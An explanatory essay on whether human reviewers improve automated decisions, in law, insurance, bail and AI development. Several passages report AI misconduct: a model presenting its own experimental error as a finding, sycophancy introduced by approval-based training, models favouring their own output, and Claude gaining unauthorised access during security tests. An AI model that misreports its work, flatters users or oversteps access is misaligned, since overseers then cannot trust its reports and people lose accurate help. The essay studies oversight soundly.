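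But the worse judges had the extra information too, and it misled them. A reviewer also has to know which facts predict the outcome and how strongly. An out-of-state address is far too weak a predictor to justify overriding a machine that is right 95% of the time. Discovering that the machine scored a family without most of its history might justify an override. Evidence that the machine never received its proper input is particularly useful because it lowers the odds that the machine is right in this case, whatever its usual accuracy.

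This advantage can be temporary. Once the county repaired its queries, the tool had the same records as the staff. Agarwal and colleagues say that clinical history is hard to use for training AI mainly because of logistics and privacy law, and hospitals may overcome both. As organisations give machines more of the relevant information, reviewers will add less in ordinary cases, and their value will come more from noticing missing or incorrect input.

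### Prediction and judgment

Some economists expect people to keep a different part of each decision, which they call *judgment*. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines judgment as working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. It defines *prediction* as using known information to generate new information, and regards recent AI as a way to make prediction cheap. Margondai and colleagues warn that people also use the word "judgment" for the skill of checking an AI's output, which, unlike knowing what one wants, may fade without practice.

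Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. A machine can predict the probability of fraud, but the bank also has to know what each mistake would cost. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs $200. If turning away an honest customer costs $10, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If it costs $50, the threshold rises to 20%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud in the first case but approve it in the second.

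In Agrawal and colleagues' model, better prediction makes judgment more valuable as long as judgment is not too difficult. But the model does not show that people will keep the work of judgment, because it assumes that only humans can do it. Their reason was that an AI had no way to discover what people value. That assumption is weaker now that developers routinely train AI systems to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Such a system may still get people's values wrong, and predicting what people would choose does not give it the right to choose for them.

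Even if people still weigh the outcomes, they need not do it case by case. A bank can set its threshold once and apply it to millions of payments. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether a radiologist or someone else in the hospital should decide if a biopsy is worth the risk.

The bail study shows how far practice can differ from a division in which machines predict and people judge. Choosing how many defendants to release is judgment in the economists' sense, and choosing which ones is mostly prediction, but the judges did both. By the study's estimates, misconduct would have fallen if they had kept their release rates and let the algorithm choose whom to release, although the city would have lost the contribution of its best judges. Prediction and judgment are harder to separate on the hotline, where staff also have to consider recent investigations and how many cases the county can investigate.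 A staff member may therefore reasonably override a score without thinking it wrong.

A machine's recommendations can also influence how a person weighs a decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if it goes badly.

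Judges also respond to pressures that have nothing to do with the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The defendants were presumably no more dangerous before the election than after it, so the judges were probably considering how much a bad release would hurt their chances of re-election.

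## Do laws that require a human reviewer produce real review?

A judge who follows an algorithm to avoid blame still legally counts as a human decision-maker. So does a clerk who approves every output without reading it, unless a statute or a court defines review more strictly. European and British law now describe in some detail what a reviewer should be able to do, but neither sets a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. An organisation can therefore formally comply without knowing whether its reviewers improve anything.

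### What the texts require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

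Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the right to human intervention no longer applies once a person takes part. An employer could therefore leave applicants worse off by hiring a clerk to click "approve" on an algorithm's rejections, because the algorithm would still decide but applicants could no longer insist that a person look again. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* quotes guidance in which the EU's data protection authorities try to close this gap by requiring human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". Article 22 may also change. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi. However, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft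 compromise between member states had dropped the plan to weaken Article 22.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may make most decisions with significant effects this way, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Ministers can also declare by regulation that a given kind of case does or does not have meaningful involvement, although that depends on what reviewers actually do.

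Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, have the ability and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant facts. The reviewer has to do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, and designing the system does not count as review. One of the ICO's examples is a human resources manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data before deciding whether to issue a warning for lateness.

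This standard protects individuals, but it does not indicate how accurate decisions are. A designer who studies results in bulk may prevent more errors than someone who approves each case. Under the draft, an organisation that relied only on such a designer would still have to treat its significant decisions as solely automated and offer the safeguards, which seems reasonable.

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,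 authority and support. Neither article mentions time to do the work, though "support" might cover it.

When a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both start with the match the system proposed, so both could repeat its mistake. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

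These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

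Regulators will then have to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers attended a course, but only a test can show whether they notice when they should press it. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for audits, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The guide lists this as an option but expects organisations to keep caseloads manageable and log every override with the reasons.

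### Reviewers who left no trace

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. But when the ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers, it found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

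Four Uber drivers sued in Amsterdam under Article 22 after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged them, and Uber said that a specialised team had then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the first court that two employees had to agree before it closed an account, and the court found "meaningful human intervention".

On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that its reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers' side. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber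 had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

The lower court accepted the two-person procedure, but the appeal judges rejected it because they wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. An interview is decent evidence, since it can give staff information that the software lacks, as callers did for the child-abuse hotline. But it shows only that Uber could have corrected a mistake, and the interviewed driver lost the account anyway. The number of flagged drivers the team had cleared would have been more informative. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures even for drivers the team had spoken to before making a final decision.

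In another ruling in October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the explanation it owed them. Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records and interviews that an algorithm at the insurer Cigna compared each treatment with a list of those approved for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed off on denials of the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed and more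 than 10,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

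Cigna had previously paid many of these small claims because having a nurse and a doctor read the file before a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Batch signing removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The review requirement seems to have protected patients largely by making denials expensive, and that protection disappeared once doctors could sign a denial in about a second. Speed alone does not prove the denials were wrong, and the former executive who developed the system said it stopped payment for unneeded or even harmful care. But doctors who never saw the file could not have known which denials were mistakes.

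### Errors that careful reviewers miss

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that it would be enough to give reviewers more time, as Uber and Cigna could have done. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise a person's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

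Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Having a person rubber-stamp decisions is enough to get around a ban on solely automated ones. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Under policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. But studies Green cites found that people often override algorithms in harmful ways, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

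Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the human reviewer isn't really deciding, although a careful reviewer would seldom disagree with a very accurate algorithm.

Green's claim holds up well on average, since later pooled experiments also found that people rarely improve on a stronger machine. It is less true of particular workplaces. The hotline staff caught many faulty scores, and a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm.

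The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop an AI from discriminating, one of the main things legislators want from them. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Participants given a discriminatory AI were as likely to follow it as others were to follow one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair AI were less biased by gender but still reflected participants' own biases. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI.

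These were experimental decisions, and a recruiter who will have to work with the new employee may take more care. But even a careful recruiter who sees only a few applications at a time may be unable to notice the bias. Suppose an AI recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. With five men and five women, the men would get half a recommendation more on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. With 500 of each, they would get about 50 more, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Someone with access to all the results could find the bias by comparing how many men and women the AI recommended.

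### Blame and proof

Green also claims that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but it relied on judges' discretion to deal with them without settling whether the tool was good enough to use. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score cannot improve sentences if it is not allowed to change them.

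A human reviewer can also end up taking the blame for other people's decisions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because the light they relied on showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

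Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

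Operators sometimes deserve blame. It is fair to ask whether a competent person in the same job, with the same workload, could have prevented the harm. A Cigna doctor with 60,000 denials a month could not have read the files, but could have refused to sign the denials.

Green would make agencies prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and later with the officials who would use it. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Monitoring would continue once the system was in use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar approval process for surveillance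 technology, in which the city council votes after a public meeting.

This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the algorithm, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. The weakness is that when the evidence is missing, Green would usually have people decide alone, which exempts human decisions from the test. The bail judges' overrides give little reason to assume that people decide better without an algorithm. A better test would compare people alone, the machine alone and the two together. Some uses would remain objectionable however accurate they were, and Green wants governments to ban those outright.

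### Review on appeal

Reviewers who hear appeals have an easier task than those who check every output. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which takes place during a decision, from human intervention, in which someone affected by an automated decision asks a person to review it. People who appeal often have information the system lacked, and their cases are more likely than average to contain an error.

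As the net correction formula showed, a reviewer who fixes half of a machine's errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs fixes barely more errors than they create when the machine errs in 2% of cases. But if 30% of the decisions that people appeal are wrong, the same reviewer fixes 150 errors per 1,000 appeals and creates 7. British law now leans towards review on appeal. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", in place of a prohibition with exceptions.

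But appeals correct only the decisions that people challenge. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal its batch denials. If wrongly denied patients were no more likely to appeal than the rest, 95% of the errors would remain even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the records and found that the test was justified. Both of these reviewers had looked at the case, so the outside doctor's independence from Cigna may have mattered more than any new information.

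Some people also defend human review because it makes somebody responsible. This works best when the law holds the organisation responsible, since it chooses the system and sets the workload. The Amsterdam courts ordered Uber, not the employees on its risk team, to explain the decisions and pay the penalty. A person who reviews appeals can then give the reasons and change the outcome without taking the blame for a system they have little control over.

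### New overseers for AI companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The agreement follows voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist.

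The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also let the government block dangerous models and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

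An internal team can see the most evidence, but it answers to managers who want to release the model. An outside auditor depends less on those managers but works for a fee and may see only what the company provides. Government evaluators inside a company could have both access and independence if they can see unfavourable results and somebody with the power to stop a release acts on their findings.

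The best evidence that auditors correct errors would be a record of the problems they found that the company's own tests missed, and of what changed as a result, such as a repaired safeguard or a delayed release. A company could write down its intended decision before the auditor reports, so that others can later see whether the audit changed it. An auditor who finds nothing may have examined a safe model or may have approved it without real scrutiny, and planting known faults is one way to tell the difference. Regulators could also trace serious incidents back to the audits that passed the models involved, much as screening programmes recheck earlier scans when a cancer is diagnosed between screenings. They would also need to count false alarms, because an auditor could catch every dangerous release by objecting to all releases.

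## Which judgments do people still make in training and testing AI models?

AI companies have automated much of the checking of their models. A language model first learns from a large amount of text, which teaches it to continue text but not to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Further training makes good answers more likely, so someone has to judge which answers are good. In 2022 people made most of these judgments, but developers have since handed many of them to AI models.

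### From ranking answers to writing principles

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the method OpenAI used shortly before it released ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

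The next stage of training needs far more judgments than 40 people can make. OpenAI therefore trained a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the contractors' choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point difference raises that chance to 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common.

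Contractors could correct any answer they recognised as bad, and the reward model would apply the correction to similar answers. But contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model also learned the mistakes they shared. If most contractors prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, hiring more of them reinforces the error, as happened when Galaxy Zoo volunteers classified too many spiral galaxies as anticlockwise.

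The reward model also makes errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to predict its choices. As they optimised answers for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. To notice such a decline in real training, a developer has to keep collecting new judgments from people.

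In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) replaced human rankings of harmlessness with AI ones. The researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles. The model then compared pairs of answers, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random. The researchers combined its 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model.

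Each principle therefore governed about 11,400 comparisons. A researcher who can reword a principle has what Abbott calls intellectual control. Rewording one can improve or worsen thousands of comparisons, while a contractor who changes a ranking corrects only a handful.

People still rank some of the answers that AI models give. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) says the company hires workers for jobs that include choosing between answers, evaluating safety and adversarial testing. But Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says Claude also uses the company's written principles to generate many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers.

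People write and revise OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document containing the company's principles for how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes that year's February revision to outside feedback and OpenAI's own research. Models were to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

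On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness the foundation and still treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. But OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in cases that instructions don't cover.

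The people who write the Spec can still change its values and boundaries. They have less say over individual answers than they did with detailed rules, because someone must interpret a word like "care" in each case, and increasingly a model does. Outsiders will also find it harder to prove that an answer was uncaring than that it broke a formatting rule, because reasonable people may disagree about what counts as caring.

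### Critics, graders and auditors

Before developers automated individual judgments, they tried helping people make them. A person ranking long or technical answers can easily overlook a fault, so OpenAI trained models to point faults out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), contractors who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than contractors who did not.

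In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues tested a stronger critic on code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

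The reviewers in that experiment mainly rejected the critic's false alarms, much as radiologists dismiss CAD's false marks. They found few of the bugs that the critic missed, so most of those bugs probably stayed in the code. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that unaided raters had marked as flawless.

AI graders go further and judge each answer without a person. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) taught OpenAI's reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules and used another model, given the relevant rules, to grade their answers. The method needs no answers written by people. In *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of medical advice, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations, and the model GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met. A doctor can correct a poor criterion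 for every model tested, but a doctor who never reads the answers will not notice a dangerous sentence that no criterion mentions.

Developers still use human graders to judge AI output on some professional tasks. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), experienced professionals compared AI output with work by people in the same occupation. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI considered the grader less reliable than the experts and did not replace them with it. When experts often disagree with one another, an automated grader compares well with them, but one expert's opinion is also a weak check on the grader.

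AI systems also run audits. With Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. One model then plays out the scenario with the model under test, another scores the transcripts, and people read the ones it rated most worrying. These readers can dismiss false alarms, but they will miss any misconduct in transcripts that the scoring model rated harmless unless they read some of those too.

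Spot checks of this kind work well for common errors. If a grader gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, a person who rechecks 200 random verdicts will find about ten errors, enough to start looking for a pattern. Spot checks are less likely to catch rare errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An AI-run search identified about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the company found three incidents among them. Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed, which it discovered in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

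Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. Reading a random sample could not have replaced the search either. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts from the remaining 472 million and found nothing wrong could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% contained an incident, and 0.3% would be about 1.4 million transcripts.

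People can still decide which records an audit should cover and what counts as an incident. Anthropic's first search did not cover all the records it should have, and rechecking the transcripts it had already found would not have revealed the gap. The company noticed the gap because it had to prepare its records for an outsider.

### Grading work and correcting the answer key

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI gave AI models a first round of tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment that set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader that checked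 only for a clear, well-supported finding might have given Astra full marks.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task in the November round. When people graded the work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

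Earlier experiments found the same bias. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models' preference for their own answers partly reflects real quality, but some of it remains after researchers adjust for quality. A model may favour a familiar style, or write in the style it rates highest. Either way, training a model on such grades will reinforce that style, along with any faults the grader doesn't penalise. A second grader from the same model family may not help, since it can have the same preference.

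People can expose this bias by grading a sample of work without knowing who produced it. Human graders have biases too, and Epoch's standard for a good chart is partly a matter of taste. But mistaking a fault in one's own experiment for a discovery is an error by any reasonable standard, and Epoch's staff caught it. They also handed over a task when the evidence supported it. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

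On well-defined problems, the human answer key may be less reliable than the model's answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

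As models improve, a larger share of their disagreements with the answer key will come from errors in the key. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems and the key on 94%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 problems, the model will be right and the key wrong about 59 times, while the key will be right and the model wrong about 19 times. The key will therefore be wrong in around three-quarters of disagreements. If a developer uses the key to reward answers during training, those 59 correct answers will count against the model.

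An expert can still settle disagreements between a model's answer and the answer key, and following a derivation step by step usually takes less time than producing one. But the expert has to check the key as well as the model's work, because either may be wrong.

Each physics problem had one correct final answer, while Epoch's tasks required deciding what was worth finding out and whether a result meant anything. On this evidence, people still judge open-ended research better than models do, but developers can no longer assume that an expert's answer to a well-defined problem is more reliable than the model's.

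### Approvals that become training data

Ordinary users also judge AI output when they approve an agent's plan or give an answer a thumbs up, and developers can use these reactions for training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. A tired user approves any plan that sounds fluent, even one they might refuse if they were alert enough to read it. If the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next users then have less reason to read closely, and their approvals become training data in turn. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is an unreliable sign of correctness.

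Suppose careful users approve 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Their approval is useful evidence, because a good plan is almost five times as likely to get it as a bad one. If careless users approve 90% of both, their approval is no evidence of quality. If a polished summary raises their approval rate to 97% for good and bad plans alike, training on their approvals can teach the model to write polished summaries but not to make correct plans.

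Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and argue for it without measuring it, but one part of it has happened. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The episode supports the claim that training on approval can make a model worse. It does not show that users became less careful as a result, which the full loop requires.

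Replacing users' approvals with AI feedback would avoid the effects of user fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that it also makes human feedback less able to correct the system. They would keep human approvals and audit them against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system. For instance, a developer could have specialists carefully review a random sample of approved plans. If the specialists reject many of them, the developer should give the approvals little weight in training.

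### The decision to release

Companies still leave the decision to release a model to people, who can delay it, add safeguards or send the model back for more training. These people can fail to act on a warning, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. The testers had noticed a fault that the automated tests missed, but they had no authority to stop the release.

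Other decisions have slowed development or release. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026, after internal tests found significant progress in cybersecurity and in coding by agents. It also reports that OpenAI delayed a model release later that month, citing a safety review. A review that can delay a release is more than a formality, although a delay alone does not prove that the model would have caused harm.

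The people who make these decisions rely on evidence that AI increasingly helps to produce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, draws partly on automated monitoring of how staff use the company's models. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

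METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk "low". But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, attributed this mainly to limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

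That doubt matters more than the agreement about the rating. Suppose a company's assessment rates the risk "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.2, so the people deciding on a release would learn almost nothing from the assessment, however carefully they read it.

Limited capabilities are also reassuring only until models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, so people must rely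 more on evidence that is open to interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of what its evaluators saw had several plausible readings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so the public cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

Outside reviewers have corrected companies' arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was part of an exchange that led both sides to revise their documents. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Release decisions are harder to correct, partly because reviews can arrive too late. METR published its reviews of the July models in October and November, after Anthropic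 had already used the models over the summer.

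## Can people still review the work of AI agents?

People have far less time to review an AI agent's actions than to review a model before its release, because the agent may take its next action within seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

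METR measures agents' abilities by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder software tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The trend is more certain than the exact figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3-minute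 to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

When a model fails half the time, a reviewer has plenty to correct. By the net correction formula, review then improves the results if the reviewer fixes a larger share of bad outputs than they spoil of good ones. METR can identify the failures because its tasks have checkable answers. A user with an ordinary task has to work out whether the output is correct, and the work may represent more than three days of a skilled person's time.

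Such a user can approve each action beforehand, interrupt when something looks wrong, or inspect the finished work.

### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are probably harmless. But 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with no approval prompts.

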